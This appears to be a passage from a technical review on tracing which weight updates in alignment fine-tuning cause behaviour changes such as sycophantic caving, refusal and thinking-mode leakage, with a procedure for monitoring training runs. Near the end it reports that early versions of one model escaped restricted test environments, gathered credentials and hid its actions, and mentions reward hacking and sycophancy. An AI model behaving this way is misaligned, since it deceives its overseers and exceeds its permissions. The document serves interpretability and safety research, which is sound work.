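The developer would learn more by watching what the heads attend to. On a separate set of questions in the chat format, the reader heads attended most strongly to the suggested letter in almost no cases in the base model and in 49% of cases after fine-tuning. This number partly reflects the answer the model is about to give, not just whether the heads read the cue. The developer could still tell from it that something had changed, but not which weights were responsible.

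The heads' activity can change without training. Placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the unmodified base model's rate of caving from 22% to 69%. To separate the effects of training from those of the prompt, a developer has to test each checkpoint on the same prompts in the same format.

Later training can also affect the behaviour through changes outside the monitored heads. The researchers compared checkpoints taken after preference optimisation with checkpoints taken after a final stage of reinforcement learning. In 12 of 13 comparisons, a cue raised the probability of the suggested option more in the later checkpoint. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the researchers then ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in the six layers just below the first reader. This moved the cue's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level.

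Changing attention to the cue at the readers alone moved the effect less than halfway in OLMo and not at all in Tulu. In Tulu, a few random sets of six layers worked about as well as the chosen layers, but those sets included the layer with the main writer. New random sets that excluded the chosen layers, the readers and that writer all moved the effect by less than 30% of the difference. The experiment shows that attention in the middle layers carries much of the change, but not that reinforcement learning changed the weights there, because attention patterns also depend on the outputs of earlier layers.

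### Reinforcement learning that brings back an existing mode

Training can also draw on an ability that a reasoning model already has. Qwen3 models write out long reasoning before answering in their thinking mode, while in non-thinking mode the prompt supplies an empty reasoning block. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameter versions on mathematics in non-thinking mode, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. The 8B model's accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 17% to 43%. Before this training, the model already reached 74% in thinking mode.

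To see where the update was leading, Zhu and colleagues multiplied it by factors greater than one without further training. Accuracy peaked at 72%, below the original model's 74% in thinking mode. This ceiling is weak evidence by itself that the update leads toward thinking mode, since exaggerating almost any update eventually damages a model, and the researchers explored the factors on the same 90 problems. Stronger evidence is that when they tripled the update, 51% of responses contained the marker that closes a reasoning block, although the prompt had already closed it. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 non-thinking responses, and the reward did not depend on it.

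Zhu and colleagues also looked for the internal difference between the two modes by finding eight directions in each layer of the original model that separated thinking from non-thinking activations on the same text. When they replaced only the trained 8B model's activity along those directions with the original model's, 75% of the accuracy gain disappeared. The reverse replacement transferred a considerable part of the gain to the original model.

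The change also passed through a small set of attention heads that the original model already used to read the empty reasoning block and stay in non-thinking mode. As with caving, this identifies the route by which training affected the behaviour, but not which weights were responsible. Zhu and colleagues trained low-rank updates in every linear layer and did not revert them one component at a time, so the new signal to these heads could have come from any earlier layer.

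### The same heads before and after training

A prompt sometimes contradicts a fact that the model memorised. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine different ways and measured how often each version followed the prompt. DPO had the largest effect, raising the rate from 59% to 96% on questions like those in its training data. Supervised fine-tuning on conflicting statements had a moderate effect, and five versions of GRPO had small ones.

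For six of the nine trained models, removing each of the 336 attention heads in turn produced a list of the eight that mattered most. Every list shared seven or eight heads with the starting model's list, whereas two random lists would share 0.2 on average. The top eight heads for recalling memorised facts included none of the same ones, so the overlap wasn't just due to some heads being important for everything.

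A direction in the starting model's activations separated cases where the model followed the prompt from cases where it relied on memory. Adding this direction to the starting model recovered 35% of DPO's gain without notable side effects. Subtracting it from the DPO model reduced the rate of following the prompt to 43%, compared with 70% after subtracting a random direction of the same size. In the model fine-tuned on conflicts, the rates were 27% and 67%.

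Gupta and Gupta conclude that the gains largely depend on mechanisms present before training. The subtraction result supports a slightly weaker claim. The starting model followed the prompt 47% of the time on the same kind of test, and subtracting the direction pushed the trained models below that rate, so it removed some of the original ability along with the gain. Subtracting a direction that the behaviour has always needed would have this effect even if training had added something entirely new that acted through that direction.

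The study also doesn't locate the weight changes, because it never moved weights between checkpoints. The heads could keep their ranks even if the important updates happened elsewhere, as seems to have happened with caving.

### Patching between models doesn't locate the weight change

In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. He replaced the base model's hidden activations with the tuned model's, one layer at a time, and measured how much more the base model favoured the preferred answer. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers, and he concludes that alignment is localised there.

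Such a patch also carries changes from earlier layers, so the weights responsible could be in any layer up to the patched one. If the tuned MLPs in layers 0 and 1 changed what every later layer received, patching could still have its largest effect in the middle layers.

Chaudhury's second piece of evidence is also hard to interpret. He predicted the patching effect from the distance between the two models' activations in each layer, using a regression designed to keep only a few predictors. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, which he takes as support for localisation. But the coefficient was negative (−0.18), so larger differences in that layer predicted smaller effects. Chaudhury also calls the tuned model preference-tuned but describes its training as supervised fine-tuning, which complicates the interpretation further.

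Approximating the patches with gradients adds another source of error. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, studied refusal in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters after different kinds of post-training. They warn that attribution patching can give a component's effect the wrong sign, and they describe this happening across many components. A sign error matters more than an error in size here, because a component that suppresses refusal would appear to promote it. They therefore measured the effects of the MLPs and leading heads with real patches. Their attribution-patching estimates use differences in activations, not weight updates, so we can't infer from them how often a training attribution has the wrong sign.

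### When the size of the change is informative

The simplest alternative to all these methods is to measure how far each layer's weights moved. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) make the best case for it in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*. They produced 1,070 models by fine-tuning 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters on ten datasets, varying the training method and amount of data. For each layer, they compared how far its weights moved with how much the model's overall accuracy improved.

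The correlation was strongest about 60% of the way through the network. The weights changed most in the upper layers, so ranking layers by size of change would have put the wrong ones first. The correlation suggests comparing each layer with the same layer in other fine-tuning runs instead. An unusually large change in a middle layer may then be a useful sign that the training had a large effect on performance.

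If weight changes in the middle layers correlate with improvement, they can help predict it, but the correlation doesn't show that they cause it. The datasets differ in many ways, and one that improves the model more may also happen to change its middle layers more. Harada and colleagues did not restore any layer's old weights or freeze any layer during training, so the layer with the highest correlation may not be the one responsible for the improvement.

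Another problem with comparing layers within a single run is that some may change more simply because the optimiser moves them more. Billa designed a control for this in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters in 240 runs and measuring how much their activations changed at seven depths. Under ordinary training, the change grew towards the output in 189 of 190 runs.

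For the control, Billa let the optimiser compute its usual update, then rescaled the update in each layer so that

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert W_\ell\rVert}=0.001$$

after every step. Each layer's update kept its direction, but all layers now moved by the same proportion of their weights. If the larger changes near the output came only from larger updates there, the pattern should disappear.

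The table gives the slope of a line through the seven measurements. A positive slope means more change towards the output. *SimCSE* is a training objective that teaches a model to tell sentences apart by their internal representations.

| Model | Predicting text: ordinary | Predicting text: equal steps | SimCSE: ordinary | SimCSE: equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
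| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |

The pattern held in some models and disappeared or reversed in others, so larger updates explain some of these slopes but not all. Small models that run attention before the MLP in each layer kept a positive slope more often than small models that run the two in parallel, but this distinction did not hold at larger sizes. When Billa used equal steps to train a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia to predict text, the slope was 0.265, compared with zero in the 160-million-parameter version.

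Even if the slope remains under this control, it doesn't show that the later layers' own updates were more important. Activations in a late layer include the effects of updates to every earlier layer, so the change can build up with depth even when all layers contribute equally. The control also equalises how far the weights move, but not how strongly the output responds to that movement. Billa did not test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, but applying the same control to an alignment fine-tune would require only one extra run.

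### Adjusting old mechanisms or writing new ones

These studies can be read in two ways. Alignment training may mostly adjust mechanisms the model already has, by strengthening them or activating them in new situations, or it may write new mechanisms into the weights.

The evidence for adjustment is strongest when researchers identify the mechanism before training and then use it to control the trained model, as Gupta and Gupta did with their direction and Zhu and colleagues did with the directions that separate the two modes. The small amount of data needed to produce caving also supports adjustment. Two hundred examples with no cues are unlikely to have taught the base model to recognise cues, but they could have taught it to use an existing tendency in the chat format.

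None of these results rules out new computation earlier in the network. For example, a head might copy whichever answer earlier layers have marked, and training might add new neurons that mark the user's suggestion. Removing the head would stop the caving, and it would top the list before and after training, even though everything learned would be in the new neurons. Gupta and Gupta acknowledge that a stable direction and a stable set of heads can't exclude unmeasured changes.

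Some training has to add new information to a model. Nief and colleagues taught models invented facts about actors, which the original models could not have known, and found weights that were sufficient to produce the right answers. The models probably still used existing mechanisms to attach a fact to a name and retrieve it. Sun and colleagues' work on instruction following is more ambiguous, because the early neurons that held much of the change may have either supplied a new signal or strengthened an old one.

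Training can also adjust a model without strengthening the old mechanism. Gupta and Gupta cite Andrew Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that DPO made a model less toxic by bypassing existing abilities instead of removing them. A bypass requires some new weights, but the old behaviour can still be recovered.

The choice of behaviours favours the adjustment reading. The Llama base model already caved in plain text, the Qwen3 models could already reason at length, and Gupta and Gupta's starting model already followed the prompt about half the time. That last model was also already instruction-tuned, so "pre-existing" in their study doesn't mean the mechanism came from pretraining. A behaviour that the starting model never shows would be a harder test of the adjustment reading.

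Someone following a training run needs to know how long an analysis of the earlier model stays useful. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Navigating by Old Maps* that mechanisms found in a model's current weights lag behind training and are a poor basis for deciding which weights to update next. Gupta and Gupta's results show that an analysis can stay accurate for a while. During their DPO run, the direction barely rotated over 800 steps (its cosine similarity to the original stayed at 0.968 or above), even though about 90% of the improvement had arrived by step 160. But the analysis shows which parts of the model the behaviour uses, and the caving experiments suggest that the updates that matter can be in other parts.

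Most of the models in these intervention studies have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and the tasks are narrow. *Many Biases, One Circuit* includes a 70-billion-parameter pair, in which reinforcement learning left the effect of cues unchanged. The relative weight change in that pair was 45 times smaller than in the 8B pair, so the result is weak evidence about what a larger update would do. The heads behind caving on multiple-choice questions explained much less when models answered open questions. Patching them undid about 16% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2b and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B, where patching the best random set of heads undid almost as many. A monitor built around those heads could therefore miss most sycophancy in ordinary conversation, even if it tracked their weights and activity.

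## Monitoring an alignment run and resolving disagreements

A team that tracked only the weights of the heads behind caving would have missed the early MLP updates that activated those heads. To avoid such gaps, a team can score every component with gradients, then use interventions to test the highest-scoring components and a sample of the rest. Gradient scoring takes little enough compute to cover the whole network, and interventions can support stronger claims about what training did.

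### Decisions to make before training

The team first decides how to measure the behaviour, before seeing any results, because someone who chooses afterwards can easily settle on the measure that gives the clearest story. The team usually needs a smooth measure for the gradients, such as a logit difference, as well as the rate it cares about, such as how often the model refuses. Tracking both at every checkpoint shows whether the smooth measure is a good substitute for the rate.

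The team then splits its prompts into two sets, neither of which appears in the training data. It ranks components on one set and tests them on the other. Some components rank in the top 20 of several hundred partly because noise raised their scores, so testing them on the same prompts would exaggerate their effects.

Using the same prompts before and after each intervention makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a model refuses 320 of 400 harmful requests, and restoring one head's old weights makes it answer 12 requests it used to refuse and refuse 2 it used to answer. The refusal rate falls by 2.5 percentage points. If the two rates came from separate sets of 400 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 2.9 points, larger than the effect itself. On the same prompts, only the 14 changed answers matter, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur by chance about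 1.3% of the time. Ciaperoni and colleagues use this kind of comparison, known as McNemar's test, with a correction for running several tests. A team testing 100 components also needs a correction, because at the usual 5% level about five would seem to matter by chance.

Every trained parameter should belong to exactly one component, including embeddings and normalisation parameters, which are easy to forget. If a parameter is left out, its share of the change ends up in the completeness gap, where it looks like numerical error.

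A *placebo run* helps separate the effect of the training data from the effect of fine-tuning in general. Ciaperoni and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on bad medical advice, and a placebo version on correct advice with the same settings. Before training, the model recommended urgent care for 29% of 93 prompts that described emergencies. Training on bad advice lowered this rate significantly (95% interval for the fall, 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points). The placebo's change was not significant (interval, −4.3 to +18.3). A team could also compute attributions for the placebo run, because components that rank high in both runs are more likely to reflect fine-tuning in general than the bad advice.

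Checkpoints should be closest together where the behaviour changes fastest. In Gupta and Gupta's DPO run, about 90% of the improvement had occurred by step 160 of 800. Checkpoints every 100 steps would have put nearly all of it into two intervals. Checkpoints at steps 0, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 800 would have divided it more finely with fewer copies, each of which takes 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format. If the team also saves the optimiser's state and the order of the data, it can later rerun a short part of the run with checkpoints at every step.

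### From scores to interventions

Once the run has started, the procedure is as follows.

1. Measure the behaviour at every checkpoint.
2. Compute a straight-line attribution for each interval, doubling the number of points until the order of the leading components is stable.
3. Transplant the updates of all the components together and check that they reproduce the change in behaviour.
4. Revert and transplant the highest-ranked components one at a time on the held-out prompts.
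5. Do the same for a random sample of low-ranked components.
6. Revert and transplant groups of components.
7. Repeat the run with other random seeds.
8. Report the results, including what the tests could have missed.

Step 3 matters when the list of components leaves something out. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) compares two medical language models with the general models they came from, and tests only the attention and MLP matrices. Transplanting all these matrices recovered 0.974 of the gain on medical exam questions for MedGemma and 1.183 for HuatuoGPT-o1, so the omitted parameters, such as the embeddings, mattered little for this measure. HuatuoGPT-o1 had gained only 4.5 percentage points, which makes its ratio imprecise (95% interval 0.962 to 1.547). If the transplant had recovered only half the gain, no ranking of those matrices could have explained the rest.

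The random sample in step 5 puts an upper bound on how many components were missed, but it can't rule out a few. If a team tests the top 20 of 672 heads and then a random 60 of the other 652, and none of the 60 has a large effect, up to about 30 of the 652 could still have one, at 95% confidence. With so few heads, it is simpler to test them all, which took Sun and colleagues six minutes. The same model has 229,376 neurons, and testing a random 3,000 at their speed would take about 20 minutes. If none of those had a large effect, at most about 230 of the model's neurons (0.1%) would, at the same confidence level.

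Group tests can cover all the untested components at once. The team divides the network into a shortlist and everything else, then builds two hybrid models, one with trained weights only in the shortlist and the other with trained weights only outside it. If the first shows the whole new behaviour and the second shows none of it, the shortlist accounts for the change. If both show the whole behaviour, the remaining components contain a backup. If the first shows little of it, the behaviour needs updates outside the shortlist.

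The update tested in *Beyond Endpoint Gains* consists entirely of attention and MLP matrices, so reverting attention produces the same hybrid as transplanting the MLPs, and the two results should match. For MedGemma, both tests gave 0.699 of the gain. For HuatuoGPT-o1, the reversion gave 0.756 and the transplant 1.024, so the tests must have differed in some other way, and that model's component results need caution.

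A large group also needs a control of the same size, which can be hard to find. In MedGemma, random sets of matrices with as many parameters as the MLPs recovered 0.814 of the gain on average, more than the MLPs did. In HuatuoGPT-o1, the random sets recovered 1.115 of the gain, slightly more than the MLPs. The paper concludes that no family of components uniquely explains the gains. But MLPs hold 87.4% of the parameters tested in HuatuoGPT-o1, so at least about 86% of the parameters in a random set of that size must come from the MLPs. Because the two sets are nearly the same, their similar results are weak evidence that MLPs aren't special. Matched controls are more informative for a shortlist that covers only a small part of the update.

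Repeating the run shows how much the rankings vary between models trained the same way. A developer that can't afford to repeat a whole run can repeat the last stage from a shared checkpoint with the data in a different order, or use a smaller model.

### What to check when the rankings differ

If the attribution and the interventions still rank components differently, it makes sense to rule out simple mismatches and numerical errors before looking for interactions.

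1. Confirm that both methods use the same behaviour measure, prompts and component boundaries. The team can usually fix a mismatch in the measure by running the hybrid models again and recording the smooth measure.
2. If the gradients came from the training batches, recompute them on independent batches. Scores that drop sharply were mostly minibatch noise.
3. Double the number of points on each line, then vary the number of checkpoints. A score that changes with the number of points contains linearization error, and one that changes with the number of checkpoints depends on the path.
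4. Compare reversion with transplant for the components in dispute. If the results differ, the component's effect depends on other updates.
5. Revert and transplant the disputed components together to find out which of them interact.

The first three checks can change a score, and the last two explain why correct scores differ. Someone who starts with joint interventions may spend days looking for an interaction when the disagreement is a numerical error they could have found by computing the gradient at a second point.

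### A worked disagreement

Suppose that three components $p$, $q$ and $r$ each move from 0 to 1 during training, and that the behaviour is

$$B=0.9p-0.6p^2+0.1q+0.6qr .$$

$B$ rises from 0 to 1.0. The table gives the scores and the effects of single interventions.

| Score | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, gradient at the start | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| First-order, gradient at the end | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
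| Straight-line | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Reversion (loss of behaviour) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Transplant (gain in behaviour) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The first-order scores from the start add up to exactly the measured change of 1.0, but compared with the straight-line scores, the score for $p$ is 0.6 too high and those for $q$ and $r$ are each 0.3 too low. The scores from the end also add up to 1.0. Halfway along the line, $B$ is exactly 0.5, so the behaviour also appears to change at a constant rate. A team that looked only at totals would have no reason to compute more points.

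The starting gradients rank the components $p$, $q$, $r$, while reversion ranks them $q$, $r$, $p$. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.5. Both methods use the same measure and components, and no minibatches are involved, so the first two checks find nothing. The third check finds an error, because a gradient at the midpoint lowers $p$'s score from 0.9 to 0.3. Adding more points changes nothing further.

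The straight-line scores for $q$ and $r$ still differ from their reversion effects, so the team moves on to the fourth check. Reverting $p$ loses 0.3 and transplanting it gains 0.3, so its effect doesn't depend on the other two. Reverting $q$ loses 0.7, but transplanting it gains only 0.1. For $r$, the figures are 0.6 and 0. The fifth check explains the difference. Transplanting $q$ and $r$ together gains 0.7, but their separate gains add up to only 0.1. The team doesn't need a new run for this check, because transplanting $q$ and $r$ together produces the same hybrid as reverting $p$.

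If the team had run only transplants, it would have found the ranking $p$, $q$, $r$, in perfect agreement with the starting gradients. It would have kept a score for $p$ that was three times too high, and it might have dropped $r$ even though reverting $r$ removes more than half of the behaviour.

The negative score for $p$ at the end is also correct for small changes. The effect of $p$ peaks at 0.75 and then declines, so the behaviour would weaken if $p$ moved either slightly beyond 1 or all the way back to 0.

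An intermediate checkpoint would show the order in which $p$, $q$ and $r$ changed, which interventions on the final model alone could not reveal. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are already at 1 at that checkpoint and $r$ is still at 0. The behaviour is then 0.4, and adding the straight-line scores for the two intervals gives 0.3 to $p$, 0.1 to $q$ and 0.6 to $r$. Most of the behaviour therefore appeared when $r$ changed.

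### What the team may report

Each stage of the example supports a slightly stronger statement.

| Evidence so far | What the team may report |
|---|---|
| Behaviour at both checkpoints | The behaviour rose from 0 to 1.0. |
| First-order scores at the start | $p$ is a candidate for testing. The scores don't justify ruling out $r$. |
| Stable straight-line scores | On the straight line, $p$, $q$ and $r$ account for 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 of the rise. |
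| Intermediate checkpoint | Most of the rise came late, when $r$ moved. |
| Single reversions | Undoing any one update weakens the behaviour, and undoing $q$'s weakens it most. |
| Single and joint transplants | $p$'s update produces 0.3 alone. Those of $q$ and $r$ produce 0.7 together but little separately. |

Attribution alone can therefore support claims about when learning occurred and suggestions about where to look next. For example, a team could report that the attention layers' contribution to refusal came mostly between steps 100 and 200. The team should add that this result describes the path between checkpoints, and that the finished model may no longer depend on those updates.

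To claim that an update produced the behaviour, the team has to transplant the update into the earlier model and show that it recovers more of the behaviour than a matched random set does. To blame the training data, the team also needs a placebo run, because fine-tuning on almost anything might have had the same effect. The placebo run matters for caving, which appeared after training on 200 ordinary assistant examples.

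Before claiming that reverting an update would undo the behaviour, the team needs to revert it and test the model on held-out prompts. The team should also measure some unrelated abilities, since the reversion may remove the behaviour by damaging the model more generally. The result applies to the model as it stands, and the other components may learn the behaviour again if training continues.

The hardest claim to support is that nothing relevant changed elsewhere. It requires both hybrids described above to give the expected result. Even then, two updates outside the shortlist may cancel each other on the tested prompts but not on others. A measured effect of zero also has a margin of error, so the team should report how large an effect its tests could have missed. Neither a low attribution score nor a small completeness gap can replace these tests.

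### The cost of missing a component

In safety work, missing an important component is usually worse than flagging a harmless one. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary intervention, which took about three seconds per neuron in the 13-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues tested. A missed component may go unexamined for the rest of the run. If developers revert only the components they found and declare the behaviour removed, a backup component they missed could sustain it.

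Gradient screening is the only method fast enough to use at this scale, although it missed about half of the top 1,000 neurons in that model. At the speeds Sun and colleagues reported, testing every neuron for eight intervals between checkpoints would take 160 days, while computing the first-order scores would take less than four minutes. Even with 16 gradient points in each interval, the whole calculation would take about an hour.

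The reply is convincing for neurons but much less so for attention heads. Testing every head in the same model for eight intervals would take about seven hours, which is practical for many fine-tuning runs. There is little reason to rely on a gradient shortlist, which misses some components, when testing every component exactly is feasible.

The team can miss fewer neurons by screening in more than one way. A first-order score at the start of an interval is zero for two components that work only together, and a score at the end is zero for two that can replace each other. Shortlisting neurons that rank high at either end catches both cases and takes only one more gradient calculation per interval. Adding the straight-line ranking also catches components whose gradients are large only in the middle. The combined list will be longer and contain more false alarms, but each takes only a few seconds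 to check. Random samples and group tests are still necessary because all gradient methods may miss the same component.

### How developers follow training

Developers publish only part of what they do, but the public documents describe several kinds of monitoring. The training section of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, covers the training environments, the training data, and attempts to find weaknesses in the monitoring of reinforcement learning. *Overview*, an outside summary of the same model's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), reports that earlier versions escaped from restricted test environments, collected login credentials and covered up what they had done, and that the final version did these things far less.

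Other comparisons are with the company's earlier releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports mixed results on harmlessness compared with Claude Mythos 5. Such a comparison can show that behaviour changed between releases, but not at which stage of training. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the company's system card for the following version section by section. That card includes a part on reward hacking during training, meaning attempts to earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

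Some of the work on model internals follows the same order as the procedure above. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another outside summary, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a post-training snapshot of Mythos Preview to break activations down into features that people can often interpret, such as "strategic manipulation". It then used gradient attributions to find the features that seemed to matter causally. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes interventions as well. Researchers looked for internal signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it, then suppressed those representations to see whether its behaviour changed. Anthropic had already studied test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on using interpretability for practical safety problems, presents that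 study as an influential example.

These gradient attributions concern features in one snapshot of the model. They can help identify what drives its behaviour at that stage of training, but they don't measure how much each weight update contributed to the change since an earlier checkpoint.

Anthropic has also tried translating activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the descriptions to help diagnose safety-relevant behaviours and checked the findings with independent methods. The checks matter because training rewarded descriptions that allowed accurate reconstruction, whether or not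 they were true.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a method closer to the weights in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. To find the neurons behind a trained behaviour, they compared each neuron in fine-tuned open models with the same neuron in the base version. The comparison helped an auditor discover behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in the models. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, which fits the view that training often adjusts existing mechanisms.

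Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more priority to practical questions of this kind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift from trying to understand neural networks fully towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months. The team wants to catch misaligned behaviour during training and deployment, find its root causes, and anticipate how training will affect alignment. One reason for the shift is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems. The team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and use methods that monitor a model's activations directly.

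Many of the investigations Lindsey describes depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of the context influenced it, and activations are a natural place to look for both. Finding which stage of training gave the model its tendency to act that way requires comparing checkpoints, and finding which weights carry that tendency requires moving weights between checkpoints.

### Standards for explaining a change in behaviour

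Ciaperoni and colleagues propose ten standards for such comparisons. An explanation should use the same measurements for both versions of the model, point to specific parts of the network, and focus on differences that accompany the change in behaviour. It should still hold when the researcher rephrases the prompts or repeats the training, and it should not apply equally to a placebo model. It should lead to interventions that change the behaviour, and to practical remedies with few side effects. The record should show when the change began, link each claim to its data and settings, and separate correlations from results of interventions.

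The medical example shows why the earlier version is needed. Eight of the 20 features whose activity changed most had become less active after training. None of these eight was among the trained model's 20 most active features, so someone who examined only those features would have missed what training had suppressed.

Ciaperoni and colleagues want developers to publish the findings in a *transition report* for each significant update and to use such comparisons when deciding whether to release it. They argue that regulation is moving in the same direction, citing the European Union's AI Act, laws in US states and Chinese rules. They also consider the objection that testing the behaviour is enough. It may well be enough to block a bad release, but it doesn't show which updates to reverse or which training data to change.

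The causal standard should be more specific about the type of intervention. In their example, the researchers replaced the badly trained model's activations at the third-to-last layer with the original model's. This raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 20.4), while the same edit at the third layer had no significant effect. They count this as meeting the causal standard, and it does show that activations at the later layer affect the behaviour. But the patched activations also carry the effects of updates to earlier layers, so a transition report that named the third-to-last layer as the source could lead developers to revert the wrong weights.

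Reports would therefore be more useful if they stated the exact intervention beside each causal claim, along with the sizes of its effect and the matched control's effect. For attributions, they should give the component boundaries, the number of gradient points and checkpoints, the completeness gap, and how much the leading scores changed at the last doubling. They should also state how many components nobody tested directly.

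### Test models that are unusually easy to read

Researchers often test methods for comparing checkpoints on *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known, unusual behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) warns that these models may be too easy a test. The study covers 33 of them, built from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some were trained on false facts, some on bad advice, and one on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats.

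The researchers ran each trained model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations. When they translated these averages into words, the subject of the training often appeared. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the most likely word was "Culinary". Adding the difference to the trained model's activations made it write about its training subject even when the request was unrelated. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models, and specific details more than 30 times as well.

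The likely cause is overfitting. All the training examples for a given model shared a subject, so the model learned to represent that subject all the time. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the data removed most of the effect, though the model then sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well. Alignment training normally uses much more varied data, so a method that works on a model organism may have a much weaker signal to detect in a real run.

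The warning applies to several of the results above, because Ciaperoni and colleagues' medical model, most of the models that Shone and Dunlap examined, and the models with side effects that Arora and colleagues used all had narrow training of this kind. The study measured activations, so it doesn't show that attributions for weight updates also look better on such models. A team could test this by training the same behaviour into two copies of a model, one with narrow data alone and one with ordinary data mixed in, and comparing how well the attribution predicts reversion effects in each.
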